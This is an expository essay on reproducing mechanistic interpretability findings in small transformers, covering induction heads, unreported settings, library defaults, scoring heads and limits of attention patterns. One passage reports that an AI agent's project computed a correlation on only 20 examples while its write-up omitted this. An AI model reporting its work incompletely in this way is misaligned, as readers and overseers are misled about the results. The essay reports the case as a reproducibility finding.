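# Reproducing mechanistic interpretability results: how unreported training settings change what small transformers learn

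## Small transformers, attention patterns and what it means to reproduce a result

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain neural networks by finding the computations inside them. Researchers look for parts of a network that carry out a recognisable step, such as copying a word from earlier in a text, and then test whether the network's behaviour depends on those parts. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and much of the evidence comes from very small transformers, often with one or two layers, that researchers train themselves. To check such a finding, other researchers may have to rebuild the small model, and they can match the original only as closely as the published description allows. If the description omits the model's width or the rule for splitting text into pieces, it fits many different models, which may not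 all learn the same thing.

### One sequence through a small transformer

A model is given the words "red fox saw red" and has to predict the next word. A tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens. In this example, each word is one token. The model has a table with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vector for each of the four tokens. The length of these vectors is the embedding size, often written d_model.

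Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds the result of its computation back to that vector, a step called the residual connection. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because a later layer can use an earlier layer's result only by reading it from the stream. The stream has many dimensions, so different pieces of information can occupy different subspaces without interfering, and each stays until a later layer removes it.

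Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. A head has its own weight matrices. W_Q turns the stream vector at position i into a query q(i), W_K turns the vector at position j into a key k(j), and W_V turns it into a value v(j). All three are short. The models in the 2021 paper typically had 12 heads per layer, each with vectors of 64 numbers, and an embedding size of 12 × 64 = 768. The head compares the query at position i with the key at every position it may see, which in a language model means i itself and the positions before it:

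s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m)), where the sum runs over all positions m ≤ i

d is the head dimension, the length of the query and key vectors. The second line is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and divides by the total, so each row of weights sums to one. The matrix A, with one row per reading position, is the attention pattern.

Suppose d = 4 and the query at the second "red" is (2, 1, 0, 1). With invented keys, its row works out as follows.

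| Position | Token | Key | q · k | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| 2 | fox | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| 3 | saw | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | red | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to 26.52, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The head attends mostly to "fox". Even "saw", with a score of zero, gets 4 per cent, because softmax gives every visible position some weight. The weights must still add up to 1 when no token matches, and heads in trained models often put that weight on the first token, where the value vector is small and so little information is moved. Elhage and colleagues therefore often draw patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, so that a head moving little information doesn't appear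 active.

The head mixes the values in the same proportions: 0.10 of the first, 0.76 of the second, 0.04 of the third and 0.10 of the fourth. A last matrix, W_O, turns the mixture back into a vector of length d_model, which the head adds to the stream at position 4. All the heads in a layer do this independently, and their outputs sum. After the final layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at position 4 into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

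Elhage and colleagues print the attention formula without the division by √d. Using the formula as printed changes the row above to 0.02, 0.96, 0.00, 0.02. Training can make up for the missing factor, since W_Q and W_K can grow or shrink, so both formulas allow the same set of heads. But two runs that start from identical random weights, one with the division and one without, start with different attention patterns. Someone rebuilding the model therefore has to decide whether to include the factor, even though a mathematical exposition can safely omit it.

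### The induction head

In the worked row, the head gave most of its weight to "fox", the word that followed the first "red". A head that does this for any repeated token is called an induction head. On a sequence A B … A, it attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

In a standard first layer, the key at "fox" is computed only from the embedding of "fox" and perhaps its position. It contains no record of the preceding word, so a query from "red" cannot match it on the basis that "red" came before "fox". Two layers together can make this match possible.

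1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before. At "fox" it reads "red" and writes a copy into the stream there, in a subspace apart from the embedding of "fox".
2. In the second layer, the W_K of the induction head reads from that subspace. The key at "fox" now encodes "red".
3. At the last position the query encodes the current token, also "red". Query and key match, and the score is high.
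4. W_V and W_O carry "fox" itself to the last position and raise its logit.

Elhage and colleagues call the second step K-composition, because the later head builds its keys from the output of an earlier one. Heads can also compose through their queries or values, but in the two-layer model they analyzed, K-composition with the previous-token head produced induction. To test this account, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though statistics about which word usually follows which are useless on such a sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this kind of test into a metric, the prefix-matching score.

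A head can pass the test for induction and still use a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position into the residual stream, then the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Their own models could not learn this mechanism because they never wrote positions into the residual stream. A reproduction may therefore confirm that a head behaves like an induction head without confirming which circuit produces the behaviour.

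### Why researchers train small models

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with zero, one and two layers, and removed the feed-forward layers (MLPs) that normally alternate with attention. This was a large concession. MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, and the team admitted to having had much less success with them. What remained was a model whose arithmetic one can write out in full. If one records the attention patterns and holds them fixed, and sets aside the rescaling step known as layer normalisation, everything else in an attention-only transformer is linear, and the one-layer model expands into a sum:

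T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E)

W_E is the embedding table and h runs over the heads. The factor to the left of each ⊗ mixes positions, and the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position separately. Id is the identity, so the first term moves nothing between positions and can only learn which token tends to follow which. Every other term belongs to one head and has two parts that can be studied separately. W_Q and W_K determine where the head reads, and W_V and W_O determine how reading there affects the prediction.

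This split let researchers trace an attention pattern back to the weights that produced it and predict behaviour from those weights. Before it, they had described patterns and debated whether the patterns explained anything. They could now predict certain mistakes, for example. A single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make the mistaken "keep … in bay" more likely, because it stores the two halves of the rule in separate matrices. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this type in their one-layer models. Looking only at a head's pattern can also hide its role in the model. The pattern of a previous-token head is a plain diagonal line, one step off the centre, and only the weights of the next layer show that induction depends on it.

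Even models this small are laborious to read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix that links the token a head attends to with the tokens it promotes has about 2.5 billion entries for each head. Larger models are harder both to read and to experiment on. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head each time and measuring what the model lost, but only on their small models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than the model does. They therefore rated their evidence that induction heads drive learning from context as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large ones. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives a related reason for training from scratch, which is that the complexity of a pretrained model can hide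 the smallest mechanism a task needs.

A small model takes so little compute to train that researchers can train it many times, which makes findings about it easier to check than almost any claim about a frontier system. Whoever trains it also makes every choice about architecture, data and training.

### Four undertakings under one name

Researchers use the terms for checking results inconsistently. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a review that found 34 definitions of "reproducibility" and related terms, with no agreement among them. Some authors use "reproducibility" for regenerating a result from the original code and data and "replicability" for finding it again with new data; others swap the two words. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) reports that the Association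 for Computing Machinery distinguishes a different team using the same experimental setup from a different team using a different setup. For a trained transformer, "the same setup" could mean the same weights or a new model trained the same way, so it is clearer to list what stays fixed.

| Undertaking | Weights | Settings | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the analysis | the released ones | the original ones | the original one |
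| Retraining with the stated settings | new | the original ones, so far as the authors stated them | new |
| Retraining with guessed settings | new | partly stated, partly guessed | new |
| Changing a setting on purpose | new | one differs by design | new |

When a second team reruns an analysis on the same weights, any disagreement must come from the analysis. Agreement shows that the original team described its own model correctly, but leaves open whether any other model has the same heads. The 2021 framework paper had to correct an error in its analysis. One of its diagrams measured how strongly second-layer heads read from first-layer heads, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of a product of weight matrices. To save computation, the team's software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which preserves the trace and non-zero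 eigenvalues but changes this norm. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head and added others, showing that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Rerunning the same library on the same weights would have reproduced the faulty diagram, so Desai and colleagues have good reason to count a rerun as reproduction only when the second team also checks that the implementation is correct.

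Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ask whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. If a head reappears when a model is retrained with the stated settings and a new seed, it was not an accident of one set of initial weights. If it does not reappear, either the head depends on the seed or the stated settings were incomplete, and a single retrained model is not enough to tell which. Whether a head counts as reproduced also depends on which of its properties must match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared public models that differ only in their seed and found that heads attending to the previous token emerge at a very consistent point in training, but in much less consistent places in the network. Olsson and colleagues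 analysed 34 models of many sizes with one training run each, so their results give little evidence of how much any one model would vary if retrained.

Many reproducers have to retrain a model with guessed settings because the originals weren't fully reported. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists an underspecified model or training procedure among the main barriers to reproduction. When settings are guessed, a success is much more informative than a failure. If the finding reappears even though some guesses were probably wrong, it doesn't depend on having those settings exactly right, which an exact copy of the original training couldn't have shown. A failure may come from a wrong guess, an unlucky seed, a bug in the new code or a mistake in the original, and the failure alone doesn't indicate which.

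Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a success that probably belongs under this heading, in a comment printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood found that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The team then replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this reversed. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent for the first head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact A B … A matches) recovered about 65 per cent, and including matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 per cent. This is good evidence for the circuit, though the textbook description leaves about a quarter of the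 induction head's contribution unexplained. But Scherlis gives no embedding size, tokenizer or dataset, so a reader cannot tell how far Redwood's models differed from Anthropic's, or which differences the finding survived.

A reproducer can also change one setting on purpose, keeping everything else the same, to test how far a finding extends. A negative result then shows where the finding stops holding and does not count against the original paper. Olsson and colleagues trained a second set of small models on books alone, and induction heads formed in the same abrupt way as before. They also varied the number of layers and found that induction heads never formed in standard one-layer models. This supports their explanation, since a circuit that needs one head to feed another should be impossible with a single layer. When they altered the keys so that each could blend in the previous token's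 key, one-layer models showed the improvement they had lacked. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, argues more generally that a link between a mechanism and a behaviour deserves confidence once it holds throughout training and across different settings.

Desai and colleagues rank such checks by rigour and hold that, when two of them conflict, the one with more deliberate variation should generally prevail. That seems right for a claim about transformers in general, but it fails for a claim about one particular model. If a model retrained with a different tokenizer has no induction head, the original model still has one. To judge whether a failed reproduction counts against a paper, one has to know which kind of claim the paper made and which settings the two models share.

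## Listing the settings a paper leaves out

Readers notice what a paper contains more easily than what it lacks, so a search for unreported settings has to start with a list made independently of the paper. The list should cover everything that someone must fix before training a transformer and measuring the result. The reproducer then goes through the paper, its appendices and its code, recording each setting's value and where it came from. A value can come from the text, the code, a software library's defaults or a calculation based on another number in the paper. If the reproducer finds no source for a setting, any value they choose is a guess and should stay labelled as one.

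Figures and totals often give away more than the methods section does. A heat map of an attention pattern has one row per token, and a grid of such maps usually has one panel per head. A parameter count can fix the embedding size. In an attention-only model with embedding size d, the matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O of a layer have d × d entries each once all heads are added together, provided the head dimension is d divided by the number of heads. With L layers, a vocabulary of V tokens, separate embedding and unembedding tables, no biases and no learned position vectors, the total is

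N = 4Ld² + 2Vd

Suppose a paper describes a two-layer model with about 10,000 parameters that reads the 26 letters of the alphabet. An embedding size of 32 gives 8,192 + 1,664 = 9,856 parameters, and 64 gives 36,096, so the embedding size is almost certainly 32. But the parameter count doesn't depend on the number of heads, so the reproducer still has to guess whether the model had one head or eight.

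Code needs the same kind of reading, because a configuration file in the repository may not describe the model in the paper. The repository may hold several configuration files, command-line arguments can override any of them, and authors go on editing code after publication. Code also leaves settings out. When authors call a library function without specifying an argument, the library uses its default value, which affects the model as much as any value the authors chose.

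### What the libraries fill in

PyTorch, a library many researchers use to write small transformers, offers both a complete transformer layer and a bare attention module. Hugging Face's Transformers library offers a ready-made GPT-2, which a user can cut down to two layers by changing one number, and a training program called Trainer. The table lists the default settings for each. In the table, AdamW is a common training algorithm, weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, and dropout randomly zeroes values to discourage memorisation. Defaults can change between releases, so the right documentation is the one for the release the authors used.

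| Group | Setting | PyTorch | Hugging Face GPT-2 and Trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, embedding size, heads | no default in the full layer or the attention module | 12, 768, 12 |
| Architecture | Head dimension | embedding size ÷ heads | embedding size ÷ heads |
| Architecture | Feed-forward part | 2,048 units in the full layer; none in the attention module | four times the embedding size |
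| Architecture | Bias terms | on | on |
| Wiring | Residual connection | in the full layer; not in the attention module | present |
| Wiring | Normalisation | after each addition in the full layer; none in the attention module | before each sub-layer |
| Wiring | Causal mask | none | always on |
| Wiring | Position encoding | none | learned vectors added to the embeddings |
| Data | Vocabulary | none | 50,257 tokens |
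| Data | Sequence length | none | up to 1,024 tokens |
| Data | Dataset size | none | none |
| Data | Order of examples | unshuffled | shuffled |
| Optimisation | Batch size | 1 | 8 per device |
| Optimisation | Algorithm | none; AdamW, if chosen, has learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 0.01 | AdamW, learning rate 0.00005, no weight decay |
| Optimisation | Learning-rate schedule | constant | linear decay to zero |
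| Optimisation | Dropout | 0.1 in the full layer; 0 in the attention module | 0.1 |
| Optimisation | Spread of initial embeddings (standard deviation) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Optimisation | Seed | different on every run | 42 |
| Analysis | Attention weights returned | average over the heads | one pattern per head, on request |
| Analysis | Start-of-text token | none | none |
| Analysis | Dropout while measuring | on until someone switches it off | off in a model loaded from disk |
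| Analysis | Score above which a head counts as an induction head | none | none |

Some of these defaults change the task. Without a causal mask, a model that should predict the next token can read it from the next position, so it doesn't need to learn induction. Others matter most for attention-only models. PyTorch's full transformer layer always includes a feed-forward part, so someone who wants attention alone will probably stack the bare attention module, which has no residual connection unless they add one.

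The analysis rows are easy to overlook because they take effect after training. Suppose one head in a layer of eight gives 0.90 of its attention to the induction target and the other seven give 0.02 each. By default, PyTorch's attention module returns the average across heads, 0.13, which hides the induction head. The main model class in TransformerLens, a library for inspecting a model's internal values, by default puts a start token before the text and, when it loads a pretrained model, rewrites the weights into a simpler form that makes the same predictions. Two teams comparing the sizes of weight matrices could therefore get different numbers from the same model.

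Normalisation belongs in the wiring group, although it looks like an optimisation detail. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. Such models normally memorise their training examples long before they can answer unseen ones, a delay known as grokking. Rescaling every vector in the residual stream to length one removed the delay, as did a separate change that forced attention to be uniform. The rescaled models also needed a normalised unembedding to train stably, so the effect can't be attributed to rescaling alone. Rescaling also failed altogether on another task, composing permutations of five elements. Still, a reproducer who guesses the normalisation wrongly could inspect a model at the same training step as the original study and find it at a different stage of learning.

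### How many models fit one sentence

Suppose a paper describes its model only as "a two-layer attention-only transformer trained on repeated sequences". The options below are invented, but a competent researcher might choose any of them.

| Setting | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 4 |
| Heads per layer | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 |
| Wiring | no residual connection; residual only; residual with normalisation | 3 |
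| Position encoding | learned vectors; fixed sine waves; rotation of queries and keys | 3 |
| Vocabulary | 26, 1,000 or 50,257 tokens | 3 |
| Dataset size | 10,000 sequences; 1 million; new ones for every batch | 3 |
| Sequence length | 24, 64, 128, 256 | 4 |
| Batch size | 32, 128, 512 | 3 |

The description fits 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 15,552 models. At ten minutes each, training all of them with a single seed takes 2,592 hours, or 108 days on one machine. Trying three learning rates would triple that. The phrase "repeated sequences" also doesn't specify how long the repeated block is or how many times it recurs.

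The count measures how much the sentence leaves open, but the results may vary less, since thousands of these models may learn the same two heads. Finding out which ones do requires training some of them, though a reproducer is unlikely to train them all. Starting from one reasonable guess and changing one setting at a time takes 20 models and a little over three hours. This misses effects that appear only when two settings change together, such as a head count that is harmless at an embedding size of 256 but ruinous at 32. It would help more if the paper gave the embedding size and the number of heads, which would take one more sentence and leave 972 models.

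### The poetry-planning reproduction

A recent attempt to repeat a well-known finding had to proceed without some of the original settings. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large commercial language model, plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The team had trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that re-expresses part of the model's computation as features, many of which people can interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

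In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin tried in September 2026 to reproduce Anthropic's planning result in four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, using six publicly available transcoders in seven pairings. This involved no retraining, so the gaps were in the analysis group of the table. Anthropic had not reported the strength of the intervention or the baseline probability of the injected word, and its figures were interactive graphics without printed numbers. Its model and transcoder were also private. Anthropic had found its planning features by tracing which features led to a given ending, but Jacopin had no workable tool for doing this with the open transcoders.

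The baselines were easy to measure again. Jacopin tried eight injection strengths from 0.5 to 100 at every position in the prompt. The best strength was 25 for the Gemma and Llama models and as low as 1 for one of the Qwen pairings, so copying a single number from the original might not have helped much. Choosing the features took more improvisation. Jacopin searched each transcoder for features whose output pushes the model towards words with a particular rhyme, then chose one to inject. In one pairing, replacing that feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline, although the injected word's probability still reached only 0.009.

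The experiments reproduced part of the original pattern. In all seven pairings, the intervention had an effect at only one position, but that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the word the model was about to write. A larger check of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature found a detectable effect in 247, always at that same position. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two pairings. Intervening at the newline did not affect the rhyme, and features for the upcoming rhyme did not concentrate there. When the models had to write a whole line after an intervention at the newline, the injected word usually came first. In one Gemma pairing, it opened 703 of 720 lines without changing the rhyme at the end.

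The intervention at the newline had no effect at any of the eight strengths Jacopin tried, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the failure. The feature search could not be swept in the same way, because a search for features that directly produce a rhyming word may miss features involved only in planning one. Jacopin therefore ran a test that did not use features. In Gemma, the test replaced all of the model's internal values at the newline with those from a nearly identical poem whose third line ended on a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain.

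Model size remains a serious candidate for explaining the difference, since Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger. He rightly doesn't call the result a refutation, because a large model could plan its rhymes even if a small one picks them at the last moment.

### How often details are missing

Nobody appears to have counted how often interpretability papers leave out the settings needed to retrain their models. The nearest figures come from machine learning more widely. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) used 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing 23 papers, nearly all from one 2024 conference. They had a language model judge how fully the papers specified each requirement. It rated 45.4 per cent of the requirements fully specified, 50.2 per cent partly specified and 4.4 per cent absent. Missing hyperparameters (numbers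 set before training, such as the learning rate) were the largest type of gap, at 26.2 per cent. Only 5.4 per cent of the requirements for obtaining the data were fully specified.

I would not read 45.4 per cent as the share of settings that a typical paper reports. About a quarter of the requirements enumerate combinations of model, dataset and configuration, so one omitted value can count many times. A language model assigned the labels, with high confidence in about 64 per cent of cases. Liu and colleagues also have an interest in finding the conventional paper inadequate, because they are proposing a replacement for it. Still, partial description does look more common than complete omission, and it is harder to spot.

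Only one of the 23 papers was about interpretability, so its result is no more than suggestive. Liu and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce 15 of the papers, once from the paper and its code and once from a reorganised package with every configuration value in one place. The package raised the average success score across the 15 from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent. The gain for the interpretability paper was 20.7 points, among the largest, and the team attributes gains of that size to training pipelines with several steps whose settings interact. The modest average gain suggests that much of what stops a reproduction has nothing to do with missing values.

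### Why details go missing, and whether code makes up for it

Page limits explain some omissions, but they are a weak excuse when a paper can have an appendix. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which compares tools for splitting a model's activity into features, puts the training hyperparameters for its new models in one. Omitted defaults are harder to fix, because authors won't report a setting they don't know about, such as a library default that spreads the initial embeddings fifty times wider than another library does. Other settings go unreported because the code or the model belongs to a company, as with Haiku. Authors also write for reviewers, who need less detail to believe a result than someone else needs to reproduce it.

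Conference rules leave room for these omissions. On the checklist printed with *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, authors state whether their own paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not they release code. According to the guidance reproduced in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, does not require code but does require some reasonable route to reproduction, which can be the release of a trained model. Others can then rerun the analysis, but they may not learn how to train a second model.

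Releasing code can make up for many omissions in a methods section, because a training script cannot run without settings such as the batch size. But those settings can be hard to find. Liu and colleagues asked an AI agent questions about configuration and implementation. It scored 67.8 per cent when it had the paper and its repository, and 92.6 per cent when it had a reorganised package that their software compiles from papers and repositories. Much of what the agent missed was therefore probably in the released files, scattered where it did not find it.

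Releasing files helps less when they are incomplete. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator that runs the code behind interpretability research and tried it on 30 projects, ten from published repositories and twenty by AI agents. Over 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure. That figure may overstate the problem, because an item failed if any one of three runs failed it, and the evaluator and human experts mostly disagreed on one of the checks, for redundant code. The individual faults are more informative. One published repository had no code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. The study did not count unreported training settings, so its figure is not direct evidence about retraining.

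Even complete code depends on the software around it. Jacopin found that changes in the underlying libraries moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights. His earlier code had also read the model's values at the wrong point inside each layer, so it reported three rhyme features as active when all three were exactly zero at the right point. Rerunning the code would have repeated the mistake, as with the faulty diagram in the 2021 framework paper, but a reader can check code against a sentence stating where the values should come from. In one of the agent-made projects that Bai and colleagues examined, the script computed a correlation on only the first 20 examples, and the write-up omitted this. The evaluator followed the written instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66.

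## Deciding what will count as the same result

Once every setting has a value or a labelled guess, it is better to decide what would count as a match before training starts, because a retrained model will agree with the original in some respects and differ in others. In Jacopin's attempt to reproduce the poetry-planning result, for example, the intervention worked at only one position, as in the original, but the position was different. Someone who chooses the standard after seeing the outcome can usually find one that the model meets. Ten seeds of a model with two layers of eight heads produce 160 attention patterns for any one text, and one may resemble the published picture by chance.

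The possible standards run roughly from weak to strong.

| Standard | What has to match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or accuracy | how well the model predicts | everything inside it |
| Attention pattern | the picture of where one head reads | whether the predictions depend on that head |
| Head-level score | a number computed from one head on a fixed test | how the head finds its target |
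| Ablation | the damage from removing the head | which other heads it works with |
| Circuit | the heads, their roles and the links between them | the rest of the model |

A model can meet a strong standard, such as containing a textbook induction head, and still fail a weaker one, such as matching the original's loss, because the loss also depends on everything else the model learned. Even so, the reproducer should check loss or accuracy first, because a model that never learned a task is a poor test of a claim about how models solve it.

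The choice of accuracy measure can decide whether a model seems to have learned. If a model moves the correct token from last place to second, it has learned a great deal, but its accuracy is still zero when only the top prediction counts. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider measured how well language models complete a repeated sequence. They recorded both how often the correct token was the top prediction and its average rank among all 50,257 tokens. In one 125-million-parameter model, top-prediction accuracy improved slightly later than average rank.

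### Two scores for an induction head

Comparing attention patterns by eye leaves much to judgement, so researchers turn them into numbers. Olsson and colleagues require two behaviours of an induction head on a repeated random sequence: attending to the right token and raising that token's logit. The prefix-matching score measures the first behaviour. For a block of n tokens shown twice, Aoyama and colleagues compute it for head h as

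PS(h) = (1/n) Σ A^h(i, i − (n − 1)), where the sum runs over i = n + 1, …, 2n

A^h is the head's attention pattern. Suppose the block is "k p t m", so the model reads "k p t m k p t m". With invented weights, the second copy gives four terms.

| Reading position | Token | Target position | Target token | Weight on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | k | 2 | p | 0.80 |
| 6 | p | 3 | t | 0.70 |
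| 7 | t | 4 | m | 0.90 |
| 8 | m | 5 | k | 0.60 |

The score is 3.00 / 4 = 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly would give its targets 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, for a score of 0.16. With blocks of 50 tokens, the length Aoyama and colleagues normally use, evenly spread attention scores only 0.014, so a score near chance on a short test can be well above chance on a long one. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to stand out from chance at the 1 per cent level, a weight has to reach 0.72 when the model sees four tokens, 0.35 when it sees eight and 0.16 when it sees sixteen. A reproducer who reports only the best head needs a stricter threshold, because among 16 independent random heads at least one would pass a 1 per cent test about 15 per cent of the time.

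In the table, the target is always three positions back, so a head that always attends three positions back, whatever the tokens are, would score a perfect 1. A model trained only on blocks of one length could learn this shortcut. Testing it on blocks of several lengths would distinguish a head that uses the shortcut from one that responds to the tokens.

Logit attribution measures the second behaviour, copying. If z is the head's weighted mixture of value vectors at some position, then

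C = z W_O W_U

is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, showing how much the head adds directly to each logit. Aoyama and colleagues centre these contributions, keep the positive ones for tokens in the test sequence, and compare the target's contribution with the rest. Written as a share, with c⁺ for the positive part of a centred contribution, this gives

LA = c⁺(target) / Σ c⁺(t), where the sum runs over the tokens t in the sequence

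The paper describes its measure as a ratio of the target token's contribution to the rest. If the target contributes 3 and the other tokens contribute 1 in total, that could mean the target's share of the total, which is 0.75, or the target's contribution divided by the others', which is 3. The paper's code is public, so a reproducer should check which calculation it uses before comparing numbers.

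Logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A previous-token head helps by changing the keys of a later head, so it can score close to zero even when induction depends on it. Aoyama and colleagues found that the two scores were highly correlated, so using both may add little to using one.

### Whether an attention pattern explains anything

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head reads. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how much that explains, and Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that attention correlated only weakly with other measures of a token's importance, and that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter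 replied to these critics, and Kadem and Zheng credit their reply with separating plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually does. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the reply more as a rebuttal that found flaws in the earlier experiments and asked for theoretical work.

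Wen and colleagues supplied some of that theory, using a task simple enough for proofs. A Dyck language consists of strings of balanced brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. In a bounded Dyck language, brackets can nest only to a fixed depth. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The obvious solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such stack-like patterns in trained models.

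The main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. This strong restriction helps the argument because a wider class of models could only have more solutions. The theorem also assumes a squared-error loss and that the model normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream.

The proof that many patterns work rests on cancellation. Take the prefix "[", after which the only legal closing bracket is "]". The construction gives each combination of type and depth its own direction, say u for square brackets at depth 1 and v for round brackets at depth 2. The value vector of an opening bracket points along its direction, and that of its closing partner points the opposite way. Suppose the head attends evenly to a start token, whose value is zero, and the three brackets. Its output is

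¼(0 + u + v − v) = ¼u

Normalisation removes the factor of ¼, and a feed-forward network uses u to detect that a square bracket is still open. A stack-like head would put all its weight on "[" and output u, which is the same vector after normalisation, so the rest of the model would receive the same input from either head.

More generally, a model can predict optimally at every length only if the difference between the scores a head gives an opening bracket and its partner is the same from every closing bracket at which the head reads. The value vectors can then have lengths that make each matched pair cancel. If a pair did not fully cancel, inserting it into the sequence enough times would overwhelm the contribution of the bracket still open. The condition restricts only differences within pairs, so many attention patterns satisfy it, including uniform attention. Wen and colleagues fixed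 attention to be uniform in some trained models, and these fitted the bracket distribution with over 99 per cent accuracy.

To test whether training might still favour the stack-like solution, the team trained two-layer, one-head models with an embedding size of 50 on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time, but changing only the seed changed their attention patterns, which were often not stack-like. The team measured the distance between two patterns as the sum of squared differences between their entries. Over 40 seeds, the average distance on one test sequence was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

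These averages are less conclusive than they look, because two rows that put all their weight on different tokens already differ by 1² + 1² = 2. A distance of 2.20 could therefore come from two sharp patterns that disagree in little more than one row. The appendix has stronger evidence from unfinished bracket sequences, on which models without position encodings were 14.51 apart on average. That is equivalent to complete disagreement in more than seven rows. Some of these models attended mostly to the current position, and others mostly to the first.

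When the team imposed the restricted first layer from the theorem, the average distance fell to 0.24. The theorem therefore describes the models that varied least between seeds, although changing their learning rate or embeddings still changed their patterns. Even when many solutions are possible, training may find only some of them, and the architecture seems to affect how many.

The result makes the attention pattern a weaker standard for judging a reproduction. A retrained model may solve the task equally well with a different-looking pattern, so a difference doesn't show that the reproduction failed. A matching pattern doesn't show that it succeeded either, because the pattern may be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, and it did so with over 96 per cent accuracy. Some of its heads had readable patterns, such as attending to closing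 brackets, that could not help with copying. The residual connection can carry each token to the output without any attention.

Attention-only models may have less of this freedom, because the construction relies on a feed-forward network to decode the sum that the head produces, and these models don't have one. Wen and colleagues object to interpreting one component alone, but they say their results don't contradict research that works out the circuit of a particular model.

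### What removing a head can show

Kadem and Zheng conclude that researchers should use attention patterns to suggest hypotheses and interventions to test them. Ablation avoids much of the Dyck problem. If a model depends on a head with uniform attention, removing that head will hurt the model's predictions, even if the pattern looks uninformative. In the copying model, removing a head with an irrelevant pattern should do little harm.

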